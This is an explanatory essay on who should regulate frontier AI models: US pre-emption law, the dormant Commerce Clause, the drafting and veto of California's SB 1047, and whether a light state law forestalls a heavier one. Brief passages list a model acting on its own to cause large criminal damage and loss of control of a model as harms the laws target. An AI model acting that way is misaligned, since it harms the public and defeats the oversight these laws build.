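# State, federal or EU regulation of frontier AI, and whether light state laws forestall worse ones

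## Who can regulate frontier AI, and what pre-emption means

Frontier AI regulation is the law on how companies develop and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have binding safety laws for the companies that build these models. The first was California's SB 53, a light law that relies mainly on disclosure. The European Union has rules in force for the largest models under its AI Act. The United States has no federal statute. Over the past year, the main attempts in Washington to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*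 (2026). The new Congress, due in January 2027, will inherit the unresolved debate over the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set a federal standard and remove some of the states' powers.

People often confuse the question of which level of government is best placed to regulate frontier models with the question of whether passing a light state law early makes a worse outcome less likely. People also differ on what would be worse. A developer may fear a heavy statute that legislators write in anger after an accident, while a safety advocate may fear a federal ban on state laws with nothing in their place. Someone can think Congress is the right regulator and still want California to act first, because Congress has not acted and may act badly.

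"Pre-empt" is used in two senses in this debate. Lawyers say Congress pre-empts a Californian law when a federal statute displaces it, while political strategists say California pre-empts a harsh law when it reduces the pressure for one by passing a mild law first. From here on, *pre-emption* means only the displacement of state law by federal law, and to *forestall* a law or event means to make it less likely by acting first.

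*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) sets out a rule of thumb from American practice for deciding which level of government should regulate. States have the strongest case on local matters that touch their "police power", the general power to protect residents' health, safety and welfare, while the federal government has the strongest case on interstate commerce and national security. Frontier AI falls under both, since a company trains a model once and sells it in every state, and the feared harms are deaths and large-scale damage. Bullock concludes that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating, but cautions that actual conditions are not ideal.

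Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He still wrote a frontier safety bill for Utah, arguing that states have stepped in where Congress has not. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, asked for one standard across all fifty states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. All three accepted some federal role and differed mostly over how strong the federal rule should be and what happens to state law once it exists.

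### Which models, and which duties

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. That definition is too vague for a statute, so most American laws instead cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a *frontier developer*. Several laws impose their heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue or spending also exceeds a set threshold.

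The threshold counts operations because no agreed test measures how dangerous a model is, least of all before the model exists. Training computation serves as a proxy that a developer can estimate in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations to train. This is a total, not a rate, and a cluster of chips that performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second needs about 29 days to reach it. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and runs of this size cost so much that nearly all small firms and university laboratories fall below the threshold.

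Training compute is still a rough proxy. As training methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that deserve attention. Cheaper chips, meanwhile, bring more firms above it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, the American bills based their high threshold on President Biden's 2023 executive order. The EU set a lower threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This answers part of the objection but leaves developers with less certainty.

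Laws of this kind are *model-based regulation*, which places duties on a developer because of its model's scale or capability, regardless of how customers later use the model. One example is Fiefia's bill, HB 286, which died in the Utah Senate. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

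*Use-based regulation* attaches duties to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and often binds the business that uses the system. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the leading American example until the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law. The 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as people's jobs and loans. An employer that screened applicants with a small, cheap model could come under such a law even though the model was far below any computation threshold. People often call both designs "state AI law", but an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the other. For example, the complaint that hiring rules burden thousands of ordinary businesses has little bearing on a statute that binds a handful of developers.

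The model-based laws share key terms. Their central requirement is a *safety framework*, a document in which the developer publishes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. *Catastrophic risk* typically means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, though some bills set the threshold at 100 deaths. A *critical safety incident* is an event that the developer must report, such as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the learned parameters, which let the thief run the model). CSIS found the same four measures in all nine laws, bills and voluntary codes it compared: a framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them. The disagreements are about scope, as EU rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American bills leave out.

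### How federal law displaces state law

A company in the United States must follow federal law and the laws of each state that apply to it. When the two conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts decide what counts as a conflict by looking at what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, classifies the Supreme Court's answers.

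In *express pre-emption*, Congress says in the statute that it overrides certain state laws. The exact wording matters a great deal, because a clause that overrides state laws "related to" a subject may reach much further than one that overrides laws "covering" it. Drafters often add a *savings clause*, which protects some category of state law, such as consumer protection or ordinary negligence suits.

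*Field pre-emption* does not require such a clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. The standard example is nuclear safety. Even there, Bullock notes, courts have limited the field to the construction and operation of plants and to laws based on radiological concerns, and have let many other state laws on nuclear power stand. Without a comprehensive federal scheme for frontier AI, someone challenging a state law would struggle to show that Congress has occupied the field.

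Courts also infer *conflict pre-emption*, which has two branches. The first, impossibility, applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, as would happen if a federal rule ordered developers to keep the results of certain weapons tests secret while a state law ordered them to publish. The Supreme Court has held that a state law can be pre-empted on this ground even if the company could have asked the federal government for permission to comply with it, or could have stopped selling the product. The second branch covers state laws that a company could obey but that obstruct Congress's purposes, for instance by upsetting a system that Congress meant to be uniform.

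Adkins and colleagues also warn anyone drafting a federal AI law that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a court may strike down state laws that the clause never mentions. They add that courts do not reliably apply the "presumption against preemption", a canon that protects the states' traditional powers unless Congress's purpose is clear. The Supreme Court has invoked it inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to express clauses.

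Congress also chooses how much room to leave the states. Suppose a federal statute gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the statute is a *floor*, a state may still require a report within 72 hours, but if it is a *ceiling*, the state may not. A floor can be awkward to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and laxer in another, such as one with a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents. Somebody then has to decide whether the federal statute pre-empts it. A *moratorium* bans state AI laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place.

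A president cannot pre-empt state laws alone. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. But an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*, and only Congress can pre-empt a state's legislation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog makes the broader point that state laws do not lapse merely because the federal government prefers another policy. Federal agencies can displace state law through regulations, but only if a statute gives them the power. The task force must therefore base its challenges on existing federal law or the Constitution. The ground that has drawn most attention is a constitutional doctrine about trade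 between the states.

### State laws that reach beyond the state

Every law needs a *jurisdictional hook*, the connection that brings a company under it, which seldom has to be a head office in the jurisdiction. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to private companies that do business in Texas, make a product or service Texas consumers use, or develop or deploy an AI system there, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A state can therefore regulate a developer whose engineers and data centres are all elsewhere.

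The Constitution implicitly limits state regulation. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court infers that this restricts the states even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the *dormant Commerce Clause*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) lays out the tests. Courts generally strike down a law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses to protect local ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Some older decisions also seemed to forbid laws whose practical effect is to control business outside the state, which would have helped opponents of state AI laws.

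In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce beyond the state's border. The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs kept in cruelly tight confinement, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Their trade associations sued and asked for the rule, while conceding that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the older cases were about deliberate discrimination, and that nearly every state law has ripple effects outside the state.

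On *Pike* balancing the justices split, and the law survived by five votes to four on grounds that do not line up.

| Justices | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Can a court weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold |
| Barrett | Yes | No, not for this law | Uphold |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in principle | Uphold |
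| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return to the lower court |

Five justices saw a substantial burden, and a different group of six thought that courts can weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. Denning (2023) concludes in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, that the rule on extraterritorial effects is dead but the wider doctrine survives. The Congressional Research Service is more pessimistic about future challenges. It expects that challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh anything, and it points to the majority's remark that "extreme caution is warranted" before judges strike down a state's law.

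The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that certain state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the argument meritless, at least for the laws that a draft of Trump's order singled out. In Axios's *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University said that a challenge based on the core of the doctrine must show discrimination between states. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, noted that state AI laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state. Agreement across that range of opinion is some evidence against the argument, but it doesn't settle the question as a court ruling would. The first big test produced no ruling, because Colorado rewrote its AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department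 both sued over it and before any court decided.

How much room remains for a challenge depends on what the law requires. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that pork producers could change their farms, keep a separate supply for California or leave that market. Online services have a similar choice if they can tell where a user is. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether they can. A frontier developer can switch off a feature for users in one state, but it cannot train the model differently for that state without paying for another training run. A duty to publish a safety framework looks fairly safe under *Pike* because one document can serve every state, so each additional state adds little cost. A state rule on how models are trained would impose a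 heavier burden, and the five justices who saw a substantial burden in Proposition 12 might well see one in such a rule. The challenger would still need a majority willing to weigh that cost against the lives the rule might save.

The Court left open the separate problem of contradictory state laws. Critics speak of a *patchwork*, meaning many differing state laws that apply to the same company at once. A company can comply with laws that merely differ, at some expense, but it can't comply fully with laws that contradict each other. Schruers's example comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. If two states ever put a frontier developer in that position, a judge would find little guidance in the pork ruling.

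The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds directly in every member state. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Californian developer that offers its model to customers in France must therefore comply, even if it did all the training in Oregon.

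## California's SB 1047 and the case for a state acting first

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from frontier models. He worked out the details with several advocacy groups. California's legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The debate over it led people on each side to explain why a state should or shouldn't regulate before Congress does.

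### From the February draft to the August bill

The first version of Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models likely to do about as well on standard benchmarks. It had no cost threshold, so a small company that trained a frontier model cheaply would have had the same duties as Google.

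Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms much easier to cause:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties
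- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

A developer could also qualify by predicting that its model would score below an already cleared model on every relevant benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the bill but pointed out in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that a developer could hold its model's scores down on purpose, or that the developer of the earlier model might have inflated that model's scores by gaming the tests.

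A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and follow a written "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. Dean Ball, a policy writer, complained that this applied the precautionary principle before training had started. Mowshowitz disagreed and called the provision an escape clause, because a developer could train first and show safety afterwards. Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* by quoting the draft, in which the duties begin "before initiating training". Ball was right about the timing, but developers could usually go ahead, as Mowshowitz said. The draft did forbid training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

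Legislators softened the bill several times. By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had made the determination voluntary and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption and adding outside audits. The final text, which the Legislature passed at the end of August, differed from the first draft on most of the points that companies had fought over.

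| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Who answers for a fine-tuned model | Mostly the original developer | The company that fine-tunes it, if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
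| State body | Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which approves an existing agency's rules |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Attorney General | Must sue if there is reasonable cause | May sue |
| Largest civil penalty on a developer | 10% of development cost, then 30% for repeat violations | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent danger |

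Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court applying it would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who helped shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that companies arguably owed the public this duty already, and that the bill would make it harder to overlook. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that some advocates thought the changes left a watered-down compromise.

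The final bill still went well beyond disclosure. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same ban applied to internal use, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. Developers also had to publish a redacted version of their protocol and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, civil penalties could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

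The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August. A day later the Senate agreed to the amendments by 30 to 9, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate therefore grew after the amendments. Calvin noticed the same pattern outside the legislature and thought many opponents cared less about the text than about where it might lead, since other states could copy California and go further. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

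### Why supporters wanted California to go first

Supporters often pointed out that the leading developers were already in California. One of them was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that virtually every AI company is either based in California or does many things subject to its law. A state can more easily enforce a law when the company's offices, staff and executives are within reach of its courts.

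In *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, Calvin says that California's power comes more from the size of its market than from location, and that New York, Texas and Florida have some of the same power. If he is right, states have more influence over AI than their legislators realise. But then California has no special claim to go first, and an opponent can fairly ask what happens when four large states each write a different law.

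Supporters relied most on the claim that Congress would not act. Wiener said he would be the first to cheer a strong federal law but didn't expect one soon. Aaronson saw "essentially no chance of it anytime soon", and Calvin noted that California had moved ahead of a stalled Congress before, on data privacy and green energy. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill. According to Calvin, her side believed that federal work on AI was already under way, that it was too early to write specific rules into law, and that the job belonged to Washington. More than two years later there is still no federal statute, so the supporters' forecast has held up. That strengthens the case for some state law, but it doesn't show whether this one was well designed.

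Wiener also argued that governments had let social media grow unchecked before they understood its risks, with disastrous results, and should take reasonable precautions with AI. Calvin added that AI improves so quickly, and legislatures move so slowly, that a government that waits for clear proof of danger will act too late. He also expected rules written after a catastrophe to be harsher.

Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, gave the best reply to this when she argued that the bill imposed "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science of AI safety. If nobody knows which precautions work, an early law may fix the wrong ones in place. The drafters had tried to avoid this by letting each developer write its own protocol. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that a developer's safest defence in court would be to do what every other developer did, so they would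 all file much the same plan, and if it was bad they would all fail in the same way. I don't think the social media comparison can settle this. It gives legislators a reason to start early, but they still have to choose rules they can easily revise.

Finally, supporters claimed that one state's law could reach the whole industry, or, as Aaronson put it, that "California suffices". Calvin explained that the bill would apply to companies that sell their models in the state or have headquarters there, and he cited the Supreme Court's decision to uphold California's pork law. The final text doesn't specify either connection to California, because it defines a developer as whoever trains a covered model and sets no territorial limit.

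This reach depends on companies wanting to stay in the Californian market. Calvin thought they clearly would, because the market is enormous and he estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what training costs. He conceded that some level of regulation would drive companies out, and that companies had held some products back from Europe. He based his cost estimate on conversations with people who knew the work, but he was advocating for the bill, so the estimate needs independent support.

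### Why opponents wanted to leave it to Washington

OpenAI argued that the bill's focus on national security risks, such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, made it a matter for the federal government. Federal agencies hold the classified knowledge of weapons needed to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, and a state would struggle to hire people with comparable expertise. Anthropic raised a similar worry about the new regulator proposed in earlier drafts of the bill, and Calvin accepted that there were "some fair points" in it.

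The bill's drafters answered by deferring to the federal government in several places. The state's guidance had to be consistent with that of the federal standards agency and the US AI Safety Institute. The main duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and a final clause said the law would not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empted it. Wiener told people he would welcome a strong federal law that pre-empted the bill. Aaronson argued more bluntly that everyone agreed federal regulation would be better but nobody was offering it, so opponents were rejecting a real improvement in favour of an imaginary one. I find this a convincing reply to anyone who says only that the federal government should regulate instead. It is a weaker reply to the worry about expertise, because Congress's failure to act doesn't give a state the knowledge it needs to regulate.

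Another objection concerned self-government. Ball warned, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that SB 1047 could effectively outlaw new open-source models "possibly throughout the United States". Mowshowitz thought Ball had badly misread the bill, but he too generally opposed California trying to act like the federal government, even in a good cause. If California forbids the release of a model, or makes the developer train it differently, people in Ohio live with the result although they cannot vote in California elections.

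Supporters reply that large states often pass laws that affect the rest of the country, and that the pork ruling allows it. They add that other states have a say through Congress, which can pre-empt a state law. But this second reply conflicts with their claim that California must act because Congress is too dysfunctional to pass anything. If that is true, Congress is also too dysfunctional to correct California's mistakes, and a bad state law could govern the nation for years. Supporters can still argue that a flawed law is better than none, but they can't also count on Congress to fix it.

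The objection is somewhat persuasive against SB 1047 because of the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It would be much weaker against a law that only required developers to publish a document.

After the veto, California Chamber of Commerce president Jennifer Barrera said SB 1047 would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). Supporters of the bill usually replied that its $100 million threshold spared startups and that the large developers had already promised to do most of what it required. No model at the time met the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours. Some companies and investors also warned that developers would leave the state, but leaving would not have exempted them from the law if they kept selling there.

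The harder part of the economic objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because developers wouldn't build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. By August her argument was mostly out of date, because the bill required a model's maker to shut down only the copies it controlled.

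The bill also required a developer to take reasonable care that many modified copies of its model, including copies other people had combined with other software, didn't cause a catastrophe. A second commenter on Aaronson's post, Nick Moran, argued that no developer could test for every modification, so the only safe course would be to keep the weights private.

Aaronson replied that removing this duty would gut the bill, because anyone with the weights can strip out a model's safeguards at little cost. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help an amateur start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and then publishes the weights. Aaronson said openly that the law should discourage such a release and that this was the intended effect. So the two sides partly agreed on what the bill would do to the most capable open models, but disagreed about whether those models would ever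 be dangerous enough to justify it.

### Mowshowitz's warning about rules in the wrong place

Most people who wanted strong safety rules welcomed a Californian law as a first step. Mowshowitz did too, and judged the February draft a good-faith effort that would be net helpful. But he also saw "a potential trap". He presumed that California could impose its will on the biggest companies for now, but not once AI became actively dangerous. By then the country might have put its rules "in a place where someone with enough upside can ignore them" and never passed anything in Congress.

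This weakens the case for a state acting first. A developer that has spent $1 billion on computing might believe its new model is worth hundreds of billions. Under the final bill, its largest penalty for a repeat violation would have been $300 million. The developer might decide to pay it, or to move out and stop selling in California for a while. A court could order it to stop, which would be hard to ignore while its offices were in San Francisco. But a company can leave California far more easily than it can leave the United States, and a state has no intelligence agencies and doesn't control chip exports. So the law would be weakest when a developer had the most to gain from breaking it.

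If that were the whole problem, the state law would be weaker than its supporters hoped, but still better than nothing. It is a reason not to pass the law only if the law also forestalls a federal one. This might happen if members of Congress decided that California had dealt with the problem, or if campaigners used up their money and influence in Sacramento. The country would then have a weak law where it might otherwise have had a strong one. This is also a reply to Aaronson, who assumed that accepting the improvement on offer doesn't reduce the chance of a stronger law later.

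Mowshowitz raised this effect on Congress only as a possibility and offered no evidence for it. It also seems plausible that a state law would make Congress more likely to act, because companies that dislike the law have a reason to ask for a national one, and federal legislators can copy rules that have worked in a state. We can't learn from SB 1047 which effect is stronger, because it never became law. Congress passed no frontier law in the period when no state had one, so a state law can't be the whole explanation for its inaction.

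Part of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how danger will arrive. Aaronson said the bill would make the most difference if AI's dangers crept up gradually and governments had time to respond step by step. He wrote that the bill might seem like tissue paper in the path of a tank to someone who expects a sudden leap to superhuman AI. If the danger grows gradually, legislators have time to turn a weak state law into something better, possibly in Congress. The trap is much more serious if the danger comes suddenly, because the weak law may be the only one in place.

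### What Newsom's veto rejected

Newsom vetoed the bill, but not on the ground that only Congress should regulate frontier models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

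Newsom's main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Any computing threshold has this weakness, and Calvin had already conceded that some dangerous models would escape the bill. But Calvin argued that if anyone could train a dangerous model for $10,000, no Californian liability rule would stop it from spreading, so the state should aim at developers whose behaviour it could change. Newsom did not mention that the final bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. However, the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so models that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

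Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is an argument for regulating AI by use, which is poorly suited to the harms the bill addressed. Someone at home could ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon without using sensitive data or making a critical decision. The bill also did not regulate basic uses as such. Its main duties fell on the model's developer and concerned only catastrophic harm, so a bakery that wrote its advertisements with a covered model would have had no obligations under it.

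These objections would have required different changes to the bill. To cover small but dangerous models, Wiener would have had to extend it to many more developers, including some of the startups that opponents wanted to protect. He would have had to narrow the bill, or replace it with another kind of law, to address the complaint about basic functions. Newsom's message gives little indication of which he wanted. He praised California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress, so the economic objection probably had some influence on him.

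His demand for evidence is the hardest part to interpret. Nobody can produce statistics on catastrophes that have not happened, and Newsom had just said that California shouldn't wait for one. He may have meant evidence about what models can do, such as tests of whether they help people make weapons, because he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He did not say what results would justify a law. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly came down to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. If that is accurate, the bill needed much less evidence behind it than a law that told developers how to build their models. But his description leaves out the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a court could not have applied that ban without some view of how dangerous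 a given model was.

GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom vetoed the bill without rejecting the idea that California could act first. The same day, he announced that he was working with leading researchers and people from industry, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

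## The argument that a light law forestalls a heavier one, tested on what followed the veto

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, many of its supporters told the AI industry that it would regret the veto. They argued that governments would regulate AI anyway, and that any later law would be more burdensome than SB 1047. If they were right, even a company that cared only about its own costs should have backed the bill.

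### What supporters and critics said in 2024

Mowshowitz set out the argument at length in his commentary on the veto. He expected California to turn to use-based rules, which he associated with the EU. In his account these would become a growing list of things that any business deploying AI must do or prevent, and they would catch the small firms and academics that SB 1047 had left alone. Like Calvin, he warned that a catastrophe could bring a crackdown. And he thought use-based rules would do almost nothing to prevent one, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The country would pay more and be no safer. (The "EU-style" label is a little unfair, since the AI Act also regulates the largest models directly.)

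Some evidence supported the claim that regulation was coming anyway. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the weeks before the veto, as Fortune (2024) reported, and his veto message promised more. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 62% of Californians in favour of SB 1047 and 25% against. Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, had helped to draft the poll's wording. Most voters had probably given the subject little thought, though, so a governor could ignore the result with little political risk.

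Some supporters made the prediction sound more like a threat, saying that people friendly to technology had written SB 1047 and that people who weren't might write its successor. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay Ball published the day after the veto, discusses this argument and quotes Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin had asked whether people worried about extinction should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill", which would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

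Ball shared the fear of use-based rules. He thought legislators would aim them at "high stakes" decisions and then define the term so broadly that it covered nearly everything valuable, much as official lists of "critical infrastructure" have come to include casinos and ballparks. But he denied that SB 1047 was a light law. Besides its liability rules, the bill would have required data centres to check their customers' identities, created an auditing industry with its own regulator, and set up a public computing programme. Hardly anyone had debated the customer checks, which Ball took as a sign of how much the bill contained. He suggested that the safety movement pursue smaller, separate bills on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

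Supporters of the vetoed bill doubted that a smaller one would fare any better. They had already weakened the bill several times, and in their view the large companies had ignored the concessions and kept saying that it would ruin California. Their doubt was reasonable in October 2024, but California enacted a smaller bill within a year.

### How one law could prevent another

One way a light law passed in 2024 could forestall a heavier one in, say, 2027 is by reducing political demand for more regulation. Legislators who voted for an AI safety law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners may move on to other causes. If the law works, it may also prevent an accident that would have led to a crackdown. But a law reduces demand only for the protection it provides. A law about pandemics and power grids does nothing for a job applicant who suspects that software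 rejected her because of her race, so she will want a second law just as much as before.

A light Californian law might also lead to light laws in other states, because legislators often copy existing statutes. Copying saves drafting and lets them point to a place where the rules already work.

Templates can also make stricter laws easier to write, which is opponents' best objection. Once a statute defines a covered model and sets a computing threshold, a one-line amendment can lower the threshold or add a duty. Officials will already have forms, staff and working definitions. A developer who expects the first law to make the next one easier to pass has reason to fight even a harmless bill. This would explain why many opponents of SB 1047 seemed unmoved by its amendments.

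Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cybersecurity policy, wrote *California’s AI safety bill is under fire* for the Los Angeles Times while the bill was on Newsom's desk. He accepted that some of the companies' complaints had merit, but argued that after a veto they would have "little incentive to work on alternative legislation", since having no rules suited them. If an imperfect law were in force, he thought, they would have to live with its defects and so would help to fix them. Lin called the law "the beginning rather than the end" of AI regulation, which would do little to reassure a developer that wants as few rules as possible. He agreed with the objectors that one law leads to another, but disagreed about whether the later ones would be improvements.

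The remaining possibility is that a light law legally blocks stricter ones. A state can forbid its cities to legislate on a subject, because cities get their powers from the state, so California could rule out a tougher ordinance in San Francisco. It cannot bind Congress, the EU, New York or even its own legislature, which can add a stricter law the following year. Few of the rules that developers feared in 2024 were going to come from a city council, so whether a light law forestalls a heavier one depends almost entirely on its political effects.

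The argument also depends on whether "worse" means costlier for developers or weaker on safety. If the heavier law would also protect safety better, a light law that forestalls it helps developers and hurts safety advocates. A campaigner can't consistently tell companies that SB 1047 will satisfy the public and tell the safety movement that it is a first step toward a heavier law.

Mowshowitz avoided this contradiction by claiming that use-based rules would be both expensive and useless against catastrophe, which gave both groups a reason to prefer SB 1047. The claim is plausible for rules on hiring and lending, but less so for a crackdown after a disaster, because a law that angry legislators write in a hurry might be wasteful and still make the next disaster less likely.

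### When a light law pays for industry

Let *L* be the cost of the light law to industry and *H* the cost of the heavier one. Let *p* be the probability of the heavier law if nobody passes the light one, and *q* its probability if somebody does. Without the light law, industry's expected cost is *pH*. With it, industry pays *L* for certain and expects to pay *qH* on top. The light law therefore pays for industry if

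*L* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

The numbers below are illustrative. With *L* = 1, *H* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, industry expects to pay 5 if there is no light law.

| Chance of the heavier law once the light one exists (*q*) | Expected cost with the light law | Does the light law pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Breaks even |
| 0.45 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 | No |
| 0.60 | 1 + 6 = 7 | No |

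At *q* = 0.45 the light law still makes the heavier one less likely, but not by enough to justify the light law's cost. The last row covers the case where the objectors are right and the first law makes the next one easier to pass. The formula also assumes that companies keep paying for the light law after the heavier one arrives. If the heavier law replaces it, the break-even point rises from 0.40 to about 0.44.

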